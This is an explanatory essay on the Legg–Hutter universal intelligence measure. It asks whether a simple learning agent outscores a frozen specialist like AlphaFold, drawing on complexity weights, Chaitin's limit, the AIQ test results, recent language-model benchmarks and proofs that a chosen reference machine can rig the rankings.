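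Under Kt, a running time of t steps divides the weight by t. A run of 10^30 steps adds only about 100 bits, which is little for a 32,000-bit program. The exact quantum calculation would add about 200,000 bits, so an environment that used approximate forces between atoms would have more weight than the exact one. It might need a few thousand more bits of code, but its running time would add only 66 bits if it finished in 10^20 steps. Kt thus greatly lowers the weight of the programs that take the longest to run and barely changes the other estimates.

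The speed prior limits the combined weight of all slow programs. Under the rule in *The New AI*, everything that no method can compute within t steps has a combined weight of at most a constant divided by t. For environments that need more than 10^30 steps, the limit is proportional to 10^(-30). This limit is far weaker than the estimates from program length, but it also covers programs that nobody has thought of.

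### Why nobody can prove that the weight is tiny

Each weight in the table is a minimum, because a working program shows only that K is no greater than the program's length. Showing that a specialist earns almost no credit would require a proof that no much shorter program does the same thing. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that there is a limit to what such proofs can establish.

Chaitin's theorem concerns any consistent system of axioms that can express basic arithmetic. For each such system there is a number L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular string of bits has a K above L. The argument runs as follows:

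1. Suppose that such a proof exists for some string.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one showing that some string has a K above L, and prints that string.
3. The program consists of a proof checker, the number L and a few instructions. Writing down L takes very few bits (20 bits are enough for a million), so if L is large, the whole program is shorter than L bits.
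4. A program shorter than L bits has now printed a string that supposedly needs more than L bits, which is a contradiction.

The limit is surprisingly low. A programmer whom Baez consulted put it at a few kilobytes, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* gives a rough ceiling of 100,000 bits for most natural choices. As an illustration, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) supposes a limit of 5,000 bits for the standard axioms of mathematics. Nearly all strings of 6,000 bits would then have a K above 5,000, but nobody could prove this for any particular string.

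Environments have descriptions in bits, so the theorem applies to them too. With a limit of 100,000 bits, nobody could prove that the weight of the Protein Data Bank environment is below about 10^(-30,103), even if the true weight is 10^(-3.8 trillion). In practice, anyone could prove only a much weaker bound, because the proof would have to rule out every shorter program.

Chaitin's limit doesn't apply to Kt, since a computer can run every program up to a fixed time and see what it does. But the work roughly doubles with each additional bit, and ruling out every program with a Kt of up to 100 bits would take more than 10^30 steps.

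Baez imagines a program of a few kilobytes that generates a universe, from the big bang to intelligent life, and notes that nobody can prove this impossible. If such a program reproduced our own universe exactly, an environment could obtain the whole Protein Data Bank by running it and looking up the right place and time. Specifying a point in the observable universe to the finest scale that physicists consider meaningful takes only about 800 bits. The archive's K would then be tens of thousands of bits rather than trillions. If quantum events are truly random, however, the program would also have to list their outcomes, and this reduction in K could disappear. Even if it didn't have to list them, a program of 32,800 bits would have a weight of only about 10^(-9,874).

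A low weight can't be proved, but a counting argument makes a high one unlikely. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so at most a million environments can have a weight of one in a million or more. A protein environment would need a program of about 20 bits or less to have such a weight. Short programs are also rare for strings in general, since fewer than 1 percent of strings of a given length have a program more than 7 bits shorter than the string.

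Scientific archives contain measurement noise and traces of historical accidents, which add complexity even though the archives are not random strings. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point about simulated organisms, where a few million random changes would greatly increase the complexity of the system.

A more exact argument uses the wrapper, whose designer has to decide which of the 256 symbols stand for the 20 amino acids. There are about 7 × 10^47 ways to do so. Suppose the designer chooses one of these codes at random after fixing the reference machine. An environment that uses all 20 amino acids and accepts only one code belongs to the domain of only one possible wrapper. Since all environments together weigh at most 1, the total weight of such environments for each code, averaged over all the codes, is less than 10^(-47). The chance of drawing a code whose environments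 have a total weight of more than 10^(-44) is therefore below one in a thousand.

Just reordering GenCast's 84 weather quantities gives more than 10^126 codes. The argument does not cover environments that accept every code or use only a few amino acids, but it holds for the rest no matter how cleverly their programs are written.

### Counting every variant of the task

The domain contains many versions of each task. The threshold for a correct structure could be 1.9 ångströms instead of 2, the queries could come in a different order, or the rewards could arrive earlier or later. Each version is a separate environment with its own weight, so these weights might seem to add up to a large total even if each is tiny.

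The variants of one template have very little weight in total. If a template of n bits reads b more bits to select a variant, it has 2^b variants, each with a weight of 2^(-(n+b)). Together they weigh 2^(-n), the same as the template would alone. If the strings that select variants differ in length, the total is still at most 2^(-n), because the programs are prefix-free.

Counting variants compensates for bits that have no effect on reward. Suppose an environment stores coordinates to a thousandth of an ångström but accepts any answer within 2 ångströms. Changing the last digits produces other environments in which AlphaFold earns about the same reward. Together, these environments get about as much weight as one environment whose program leaves those digits out. This is another reason why 13 trillion bits overstates the complexity penalty for including the Protein Data Bank, though the bits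 that determine which answers are correct still count in full.

A billion unrelated templates of about 2,000 bits each would raise the domain's total weight only from 10^(-602) to 10^(-593). For that weight to reach one in a million, about one in every million possible 2,000-bit strings would have to be a program for a protein environment.

### From mediocre to superhuman

The domain environments with the greatest weight are probably those with the easiest queries. For example, a chain of 30 copies of alanine, one of the simplest amino acids, tends to coil into a regular helix, and a short formula gives the position of each atom in its backbone. If a program for this task took 300 bits, the task's weight would be about 10^(-90), far above anything in the table. AlphaFold would earn the reward, but so would a program that contained only the formula. Similarly, the correct weather forecast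 for a uniform atmosphere at rest with no source of heat is no change.

A superhuman system scores higher than a mediocre one only through environments where the two earn different rewards. One example is the task of predicting the shape of a natural protein that AlphaFold gets right to within 2 ångströms and an older method does not. If environments of this kind have a combined weight of 10^(-602), and the older method has an average value of 0.3 in them and AlphaFold 0.9, the step from mediocre to superhuman adds 0.6 × 10^(-602), or 6 × 10^(-603), to the score.

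The length of the protein affects the score far more than the quality of the prediction. Each additional amino acid adds 4.3 bits for the sequence and 5 for the shape, which divides the weight by about 600. Tripling the agent's value from 0.3 to 0.9 doesn't offset even two extra bits, which divide the weight by four.

GenCast's lead over conventional forecasts is smaller. If the physics-based ensemble had a value of 0.80 in the simulated dry atmosphere and GenCast had 0.85, the difference would add 5 × 10^(-4,818) to GenCast's score. AlphaFold's gain of 6 × 10^(-603) is far larger, but an agent would gain as much by raising its value in an environment of 5 bits by 2 × 10^(-601).

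## Would a weak general learner outscore the specialist?

Legg and Hutter argued that a weak general learner would outscore a specialist, using Deep Blue as their example. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue scores low elsewhere, so its universal intelligence is very low. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

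Programs that learned their games from experience can be just as brittle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) tested game-playing agents on easier versions of their games. The agents failed at tasks such as crossing a road with no moving cars or catching the ball in Pong against a weaker opponent.

Legg and Hutter's example of a weak general learner is an agent that keeps a table of observations and actions, with statistics on the reward that followed each pair. When it meets an observation again, it takes the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. They consider it "immediately clear" that many environments, simple and complex, have some structure that this agent would exploit. They conclude that it earns more than a random agent in "almost all" environments, and so has a higher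 score. They think it also outscores Deep Blue, because Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities in the most basic environments.

Two small environments show how slightly better learners outscore the table learner. In the alternating environment, the agent chooses between up and down and receives no observations. In round k it earns 2^(-k) if its action differs from its previous action, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to alternate, but the table learner keeps only one average for up and one for down, so it cannot connect an action with the one before. Legg and Hutter's next agent has a table that also covers the last two actions, rewards and observations. Taken literally, that table would help less than they suggest, because the reward available changes every round and a history containing a positive reward never recurs. The larger table works if it records only whether an action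 earned a reward, not how much.

The other environment is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest, which earns 2^(-k-4) in round k, or climb, which earns nothing. Once at the top, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, earning 2^(-k) for that round. Resting in rounds 1 and 2 earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly rest. Legg and Hutter therefore describe a third learner, which adds up its estimates of the next two rewards and so has a reason to climb. In each case the more flexible agent should have the higher score, though they acknowledge that such rankings are usually hard to establish for more complex agents.

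### When the learner wins

The comparison comes down to a single condition. The learner outscores the specialist exactly when

Σ(outside) 2^(-K(μ)) · [V(learner, μ) − V(specialist, μ)] > Σ(inside) 2^(-K(μ)) · [V(specialist, μ) − V(learner, μ)]

The left sum covers the environments outside the specialist's domain, and the right sum covers those inside it. The right side cannot exceed the domain weight.

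Suppose the specialist's domain weighs as much as one program of 1,000 bits, or about 10^(-301), which is generous compared with the estimate of 10^(-602) for predicting the shape of a small natural protein. If the learner earns 0.1 more than the specialist in one environment of 30 bits, that advantage is worth 0.1 × 2^(-30), or about 9 × 10^(-11). This is about 290 orders of magnitude more than a perfect score across the whole domain. A gain of 0.1 in an environment of 996 bits would still outweigh the domain. Even the easiest protein queries, with an estimated weight of about 10^(-90), would add far too little to offset the advantage in the 30-bit environment.

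These figures leave out environments outside the specialist's domain where the learner earns less than the specialist. The programs for these environments can be just as short as those for the environments where it earns more. If the losses outweighed the gains by even one part in a trillion, the specialist would score higher, and its knowledge of proteins would have made no noticeable difference. The result in effect depends on how the learner compares with the specialist's default behaviour.

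### Where learning costs reward

Legg and Hutter assert the learner's advantage but do not prove it. A shorter survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), also calls it "clear" that the measure ranks simple agents correctly. The claim about almost all environments is doubtful if taken literally, because there are infinitely many environments where the reward doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and every agent earns the same in those. The score depends on the weight of the environments where the learner gains, compared with the weight of those where it loses.

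The table below adds the learner to the earlier comparison of constant and random actions. There are again two actions, and the table shows the average share of the available reward if rewards halve each round. The learner values untried actions at zero and breaks ties at random.

| What the environment rewards | Constant action | Random action | Table learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular action | 1 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
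| Repeating the previous action | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Changing from the previous action | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Guessing a fair coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the learner has an even chance of finding the right action in each round. Once it finds that action, it takes it 95 percent of the time, 90 percent by choice and 5 percent by luck. Its overall score stays below 0.95 because half of the reward is available in the first round, before it has learned anything.

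The third row is Legg and Hutter's alternating environment, where the table learner does worse than an agent that acts at random. Suppose it switches from up to down and earns a reward. It records the reward under down, not under the switch, so it keeps choosing down and earns nothing. The table learner also does worse than random on the slide, where the same method gives it a value of about 0.19, compared with about 0.23 for random actions. An agent that always rests earns 0.06 there, and one that always climbs earns 0.33, the maximum for any agent. A specialist whose default action happened to be "climb" would therefore do at least as well on the slide as any learner.

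Counting the first row twice, once for each action, gives five environments. If they are weighted equally, the learner averages 0.56 and both defaults average 0.50. The learner's whole advantage comes from the environments that reward one particular action, since its gain from repetition and its loss from change cancel out.

That advantage is fragile. A specialist that always outputs 0 earns 0.35 more than the learner in the environment that rewards 0, and 0.65 less in the environment that rewards 1. The specialist scores higher across the two if the first environment has more than about 1.9 times the weight of the second, which a program one bit shorter would give it. If the reward is spread evenly over many rounds, the learner earns about 0.95 in both environments, and the specialist needs 19 times the weight, or a program more than four bits shorter. Either difference in length could arise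 from an accident of how the reference machine represents symbols, and researchers have proved that a contrived machine can reverse rankings.

Exploration is also risky when mistakes are permanent. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes receives the note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the 13th round. They use the example to show that the most intelligent choice is not always the most successful one. Traps can lower the table learner's score even when it has learned what to do.

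Suppose that one action earns a thousandth of a point in each of 1,000 rounds, and the other ends the game. Even after finding the safe action, the learner takes the fatal one in 5 percent of rounds. It also has an even chance of losing immediately, so it survives for about ten rewarded rounds on average and earns about 0.01. An agent that always takes the same action earns either 1 or 0, so it averages 0.5 if the two versions of the game have equal weight. Balanced weights therefore don't guarantee that the learner wins. An agent that explored less as its evidence grew would lose less, but Legg and Hutter's learner always explores in 10 percent of rounds.

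An environment can even be designed to defeat the learner. The learner's rule is short, so a program can compute from the history which action the learner prefers and reward only the other one. The learner would earn about 5 percent of the reward, while a random agent would earn half. If the program took 300 bits, the learner would score about 2 × 10^(-91) less than the random agent in this environment, a loss over 200 orders of magnitude larger than the value of the entire 1,000-bit domain. The loss is harmless only because the learner can gain even more in much shorter environments.

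The learner can outscore the specialist only if most of the weight on environments where their scores differ lies on those that keep rewarding a previously rewarded action. Fatal traps must also be relatively rare, and the reference machine must not be biased much towards the specialist's default action. The simplicity weighting makes this plausible. A program that always rewards the same action needs no memory, whereas one that rewards a change has to store the previous action, and one with a trap has to record whether the agent has fallen into it. In most programming languages, the extra instructions add several bits. This argument about typical languages is not a proof, so it helps to look at results from randomly generated environments.

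### The Algorithmic IQ test

Legg and Veness call their sampling test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They chose BF for it partly because almost any string of BF symbols is a valid program. In each round, the test writes the agent's latest action and a history of earlier ones to the program's input tape, then runs the program. The first output symbol, rescaled to between -100 and 100, is the reward, and the second is the observation.

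Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments could involve chance. They removed pointless code, such as a plus sign followed by a minus sign, and discarded programs that never read the input or never wrote output. A program also had to finish each round within 1,000 steps, and about 90 percent did. In the standard version, the tape has five symbols, which gives the agent five possible actions.

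The sampled environments are very short programs. Almost 40 percent had ten symbols (about 33 bits) or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but they could not make sense of many programs once the length reached 30 symbols (about 100 bits). A 1,000-bit protein environment would need about 300 symbols. The chance that a sample of 10,000 programs would include it is about 10^(-297), so a protein specialist's skill would in practice never affect its test result.

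Because AIQ includes the mirror-image environments, AlphaFold in a simple wrapper would have an expected score of 0, the same as a random agent. Any learner that scores above 0 would therefore beat it.

Legg and Veness tested five learners:

- Freq keeps the average reward for each action and ignores observations. It usually takes the best action and sometimes a random one, which makes it even simpler than Legg and Hutter's table learner.
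- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action after each observation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps.
- HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI. It learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures before it acts.

In runs of 100,000 rounds, all five scored above the random agent, and their scores rose in the order of the list. In shorter runs, every learner scored lower because it had less time to use what it had learned. MC-AIXI also lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to train, but the other four kept their order.

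Legg and Veness published the scores as a graph, but Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiment and gave more figures in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016). His best results for the four simpler learners were all within 1.4 points of the originals. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than the original at 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, possibly because the original settings were unknown. Vadinský plotted the average scores of all five learners on a scale from 25 to 60, so even Freq scored well above the zero that a specialist would get.

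These scores do not depend on careful tuning. Vadinský ran MC-AIXI with 840 different combinations of settings, and at 100,000 rounds they averaged 47.5 points. The weakest group of settings in the analysis still averaged 26.8, and the strongest averaged 51.9. Versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, compared with 49.5 for those that planned two to five steps ahead. Legg and Hutter invented their slide environment to illustrate the value of planning, and in Vadinský's tests planning also raised scores across thousands of environments that were not designed to reward it.

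The number of available actions matters more than Legg and Veness thought. They reported much the same results with 2, 10 and 20 symbols as with 5. When Vadinský varied the number, the agents' ranking changed, and every learner except Freq scored lower as the number of actions grew. The settings may have been tuned too closely to the five-symbol version. In the published paper, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judges the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine.

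Large alphabets matter for this comparison because a wrapped AlphaFold needs many symbols. With an alphabet of 256, a table learner has a 1 in 256 chance of finding the rewarded action in each round. If the rewards halve each round, its value is about 0.007, while a random or constant action averages about 0.004. This advantage is a small fraction of the 0.15 it had with two actions. If the reward is spread evenly over 1,000 rounds, the learner has time to search and its value is about 0.67.

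More powerful learning algorithms do not seem to score much higher. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, vanilla policy gradient and proximal policy optimisation. Both train a neural network to choose actions directly. The network starts untrained and learns in each environment, unlike the frozen game-players that Delfosse and Blüml tested. With enough training, both methods reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning, but they did much worse in short runs. In environments this simple, Q-learning's table is as good as a network and learns faster.

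People may not have much advantage either. In a master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) tested human volunteers and a Q-learning program in the same kind of generated environments. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning in related experiments with three to nine states. They suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than humans.

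AIQ comes closer to the measure's own environments than any other test researchers have run. It samples programs at random, tells the agent nothing about the rules, and includes short programs far more often than long ones. There is good evidence that even a very weak learner beats a frozen specialist under these conditions. But AIQ differs from the original formula in two ways that help the learner. First, its main results come from long runs in which every round counts equally, whereas the formula also includes environments that give almost all their reward in the first few rounds. When Legg and Veness discounted later rewards, the results resembled those of shorter runs. Second, the mirror images prevent any constant action from being a lucky choice overall. The learner needs this balance between actions, and because AIQ builds it in, the test cannot show whether an ordinary reference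 machine would provide it.

### Language models in unfamiliar environments

Most general AI systems today are language models, which are much more capable than a table of averages. No published test gives them a large sample of very short interactive programs, but several tests share some of the measure's features.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, keeps the link between difficulty and program length. Models taking the test continue sequences, and each item's difficulty is rated by a form of Kt, a complexity measure that counts both program length and running time. The reference machine is a language model, so the programs are prompts in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Across twelve language models, performance tended to be lower on items with a higher Kt (rank correlation -0.79).

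*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also bases a test for language models on algorithmic complexity. According to Hernández-Orallo, the test consists mostly of binary sequences, and models asked for the underlying pattern mostly returned the equivalent of an instruction to print the sequence. Both tests measure only prediction. The models take no actions that affect what happens next, so they have nothing to explore. Legg and Veness made the same objection to an early version of Hernández-Orallo's test.

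*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) describes an interactive test in which language models play two-player strategy games that a language model invented and coded. The models that played them had trouble planning over several turns and applying a game's written description to new situations. The games were new, but the players received the rules in words, whereas an agent in a Legg–Hutter environment has to work out the rules and the goal from its observations and rewards.

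ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that François Chollet and the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, also withholds the rules. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A common failure was to learn what an action did nearby but misunderstand the game as a whole.

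Within months, scores had risen almost to the maximum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the adapted software, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. It reduced each game to a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapted software. In a separate competition, where entries had to be open source and run offline, the winner scored 72.56 percent.

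The software between the model and the game plays the same role as AlphaFold's wrapper. The standard version keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward. The adapted version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the model's extra reasoning turned off, the difference is even larger, at 35.2 percent against 96.7 percent. The adapted version is closer to Legg and Hutter's definition because it preserves more of the agent's history, and their definition lets an action depend on all of that history.

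Other wrappers can also produce high scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100 percent on the public demonstration games in July. Tycho has a language model write a program that simulates the game, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan.

Like the Legg–Hutter measure, ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules and the goal. Its emphasis on using few actions also matches the many Legg–Hutter environments in which early rewards count most. But its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, whereas Legg–Hutter environments can involve chance and reward almost anything. The designers based the games on basic human concepts and set the difficulty by testing people, not by measuring program length.

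A game with several hand-designed levels probably takes thousands of bits to specify, so a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would directly add about as little to a system's Υ as protein skills add to AlphaFold's. The result is still evidence of simpler abilities. A system that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people should also be able to notice which of two actions gives more reward, and environments of that kind carry most of the weight in Υ. The agents that failed on easier versions of their own Atari games are a reason to be cautious about inferring simple abilities from complicated ones, but they had trained on particular games, while GPT-6 Astra had to learn the rules of each new game as it played.

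## Does the ranking depend on the choice of reference machine?

The weak learner's lead over a frozen specialist comes from very short programs, and the reference machine determines which programs are short. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, and for some purposes that bound is enough. Leike and Hutter give the example of a universal predictor, a theoretical program that guesses the next bit of a sequence and gives simpler explanations more weight. If a program generates the sequence, the number of wrong guesses is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's K. Changing the machine can therefore add only a fixed number of wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

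Universal intelligence has no such safeguard, because a constant difference in K changes an environment's weight by a constant factor. Suppose one environment has a K of 5 bits and another 10 bits. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B earns the reverse. On these two environments alone, agent A scores 0.0282 and agent B scores 0.0040. If a different reference machine swaps the two K values, agent B leads by a factor of seven, even though each K has changed by only 5 bits, which is less than one character of text.

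More complicated environments may have too little weight to correct a wrong ranking. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Bill Hibbard pointed out that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score. A few lucky moves early in the simplest environments can give a poor agent a lead that a better agent cannot make up in the difficult ones.

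The constant does give some protection against reordering when two environments differ greatly in length. Let a be the length of the translator that runs the new machine's programs on the old machine, and b the length of the translator in the other direction. Changing machines can then change the gap between the complexities of any two environments by at most a + b bits. By the earlier estimate, an environment whose task is to predict the shape of one small natural protein takes about 2,000 bits. It can become simpler than a 30-bit game only if the two translators total at least about 1,970 bits.

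That is about 246 bytes, which is short for a program that runs one programming language inside another. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a reversal between two ordinary languages. But a + b is a worst case, which a machine would reach only if it made the programs for protein tasks in particular much shorter. There is no reason to expect an ordinary language to do that.

### Machines built to favour one agent

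Hibbard showed how to build a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment we choose. The one-bit program 1 runs the chosen environment, which gives it a weight of 1/2. A program that starts with eleven zeros runs whatever follows them as an ordinary machine would. All other programs run forever without producing anything. The remaining environments have a combined weight of at most 1/2,048, so every agent's score is half the value it achieves in the chosen environment plus less than 0.0005.

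Suppose the chosen environment is the 2,000-bit protein task, and AlphaFold has a value of 0.9 there. AlphaFold then scores about 0.45, while an agent that gets no reward on the task scores less than 0.0005, however well it does elsewhere. AlphaFold's score comes from its skill at the task, which counts only because someone built that protein into the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter found a way to favour an agent that has no skill at all. They start by blending all the environments of an ordinary machine according to their weights. An agent's expected reward in this blend, called ξ, is its universal intelligence. They then choose any computable policy π and define a new environment ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν sends the same observations and rewards as ξ. After the agent's first departure from π, ν never gives a reward again. The rigged machine combines the two:

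ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The punishing environment gets at least half of the total weight, and the weight of every other environment is multiplied by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

Leike and Hutter call this set of initial probabilities a dogmatic prior, because it makes AIXI conform to π however arbitrary π is. If ε is 0.001, an AIXI built for this machine initially assigns a probability of about 99.9 percent to being in ν. That probability doesn't change while AIXI follows π, because ν and ξ behave identically until it departs from π. Any departure has an expected value below 0.001, so AIXI follows π as long as the expected value of doing so is higher than that. If π predicted every third bit correctly and the rest incorrectly in a bit-prediction game, AIXI would also get only a third of the bits right, while random guesses would get half.

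The same construction leads to their Corollary 15, which states that for any computable policy, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Let Υ be the policy's score on the ordinary machine. The policy never triggers the punishment, so on the rigged machine it scores ½(1 + ε)Υ. No other agent can earn more than Υ in ν or more than 1 in ξ, so none can score above ½Υ + ½ε. The policy is therefore within ½ε of the best possible score.

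A frozen AlphaFold 2 with a constant default action is a computable policy, so the corollary covers it. Suppose it scores 0.0158 on the ordinary machine. On a rigged machine with an ε of 0.001, its score halves to 0.0079, and no agent scores more than 0.0084. AlphaFold ranks near the top because the rigged machine lowers the scores of all better agents to about the same level.

### What a rigged machine costs

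Leike and Hutter also list how many bits it takes to translate between the two machines. Running the rigged machine's programs on the ordinary one takes at most about

K(U) + K(π) + K(ε)

bits. K(U) is the length of the program with which the ordinary machine simulates itself, and K(ε) is usually small. For AlphaFold, the main cost is K(π), the length of the shortest description of its behaviour. The parameters alone take up about 3 billion bits in their raw form. The protein databases would add far more. At an average of 300 amino acids, each billion sequences takes about 1.3 trillion bits before compression.

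Translating a program from the ordinary machine to the rigged one adds only log2(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits for an ε of 0.001 and 20 bits for an ε of one millionth. A list of complexities on the rigged machine would therefore look almost normal, except for the punishing environment, which takes billions of bits or more to describe on the ordinary machine and about one bit on the rigged one.

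Leike and Hutter point out that the trick also works for an agent that does nothing. A near-maximum score on some machine is therefore no evidence that AlphaFold is intelligent. If anything, a rule that penalised machines for their length would make such a score easier to arrange for the do-nothing agent than for AlphaFold, because a rule such as "always output 0" takes a few bits to describe instead of billions.

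An even simpler reference machine can give AIXI a score near zero. In Leike and Hutter's version of the framework, the agent acts before it has seen anything. For Corollary 14, they define an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one an AIXI built for the ordinary machine would take, and gives full reward forever if it is any other. They give this environment a weight of 1 − ε, so that AIXI scores at most ε and every agent with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε.

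If AlphaFold's default symbol differs from AIXI's first action, AlphaFold scores at least 0.999 on a machine with an ε of 0.001. So does an agent that outputs only that default symbol. With an alphabet of 256 symbols, the builder needs only 8 bits to specify the losing action, and the machine contains no information about proteins.

AIXI is the highest scorer only when it and the measure use the same machine, so the result does not contradict that status. An AIXI rebuilt for the new machine would start with a winning action. Leike and Hutter also prove the converse, that an AIXI built for a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum on the ordinary one.

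### No agent is worse everywhere

No two agents can be ranked without using weights. A general learner would score higher than AlphaFold on every reference machine if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter's Theorem 18 rules this out. By that theorem, every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which means that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

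The proof finds an environment in which the supposedly inferior agent wins:

1. Suppose that a learner does at least as well as AlphaFold everywhere and better somewhere.
2. The two agents must then act differently at some point. Find a history that both could reach and after which their next actions differ.
3. Define an environment that replays the observations and rewards of this history whatever the agent does. It then looks at the next action. If the action is AlphaFold's, it gives full reward forever, and otherwise it gives none.
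4. AlphaFold earns more than the learner in this environment, which contradicts the first step.

The environment is always computable because its program needs only one finite history and one action. The same argument applies to the do-nothing agent and to an agent that tries to fail.

Together with Hibbard's machine, the proof shows that any two agents that ever choose different actions in the same situation can be ranked in either order, depending on the reference machine. AlphaFold ranks above the learner if the machine gives half of all the weight to the environment in step 3, and the order reverses if that weight goes to the version that rewards the learner's action.

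A reference machine can also produce a tie. Suppose only the first m rounds count and there are two actions. On the machine that Leike and Hutter describe, every program starts with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether to swap the two actions in one of the rounds. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the mix of environments is the same whatever actions an agent chooses. AlphaFold, the table learner and AIXI therefore get the same score. The machine is simple to describe, because its builder has to specify only m and the swapping rule, but it makes ordinary programs m bits longer.

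Alexander and Hutter's symmetry condition blocks some of this rigging. Under it, any reward a machine assigns to "always output 0" must be matched by an equal punishment in the mirror-image environment. The do-nothing agent therefore cannot get a high score, and the simple wrapped AlphaFold cannot get any credit. The condition does not settle how agents that respond to reward should rank, since many machines satisfy it.

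### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter say that people should regard their rigged machines as unnatural, but defining a natural machine is harder. They discuss a rule that would accept only machines with short translators to and from some agreed machine. This would exclude a machine with billions of bits of AlphaFold inside it, but might admit one that favours a very simple policy. Someone would also have to choose the agreed machine, which again raises the question of what makes a machine natural.

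In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid having to choose a reference machine. As Leike and Hutter describe it, his approach gives each universal machine a probability of simulating each other machine, which is higher when the translator is shorter. These probabilities define a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Müller found that no stable pattern exists.

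Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, mentions Legg and Hutter's simpler proposal to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states. Such a machine would be too small to contain a stored protein or a copy of AlphaFold. But the program for an environment that rewards the symbol 0 could still be one bit shorter than the program for one that rewards the symbol 1. In the earlier two-action example with halving rewards, a one-bit difference was enough to rank a specialist that always outputs 0 above the table learner.

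Giving all environments equal weight does not avoid the choice either. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved this for a version of the measure with finitely many environments. In the 2009 version of the argument, no environment returns to an earlier state, and all environments with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, because past observations carry no information about what comes next. To rank agents, a measure has to favour environments whose past helps to predict their future, and there are many ways to do that.

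Hibbard suggests using an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic as the reference machine, because people describe the physical world mostly in numbers. Actions and observations would also be numbers. This would make the test's environments more like the real world, but it would hardly change the estimates for weather models, because the figure of 16,000 bits for a simulated dry atmosphere already came from code in an ordinary programming language.

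Experimental evidence on ordinary machines is limited. BF was the first and only language Legg and Veness tried, and they took its sensible results as a hopeful sign that it isn't a special case. The results stayed much the same when they reversed the order of reward and observation, gave the agent more observation symbols, or allowed longer computations. These are small changes to one language, and Vadinský later found that even the number of symbols could change the agents' ranking.

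Legg and Veness also expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to do well on any reference machine if they can practise on sample environments before the test. In the game that punishes AIXI's opening action, a few practice runs would reveal the penalty. Practice would also help a simple learner that kept its statistics from one environment to the next. A frozen AlphaFold cannot learn from practice, so its score depends entirely on whether the machine suits its existing behaviour.

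### A machine that knows about the world

A simple reference machine gives the most weight to small abstract puzzles. Legg and Veness consider replacing it with a complex one, but warn that complex machines could favour environments with bizarre structures. They think the best complex machine would closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in reality. A moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They chose BF for their first tests partly because a realistic machine would be far harder to build.

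A realistic reference machine would raise AlphaFold's score enormously, but the score would still be low. Suppose that one in every million real-world challenges is to predict a protein's shape. The domain weight would then be 10^(-6), compared with roughly 10^(-602) for the small-protein task. A perfect protein model could gain at most a millionth of a point from predicting proteins. A general learner that averaged a hundred-thousandth of a point more than the protein model on everything else would still score higher overall.

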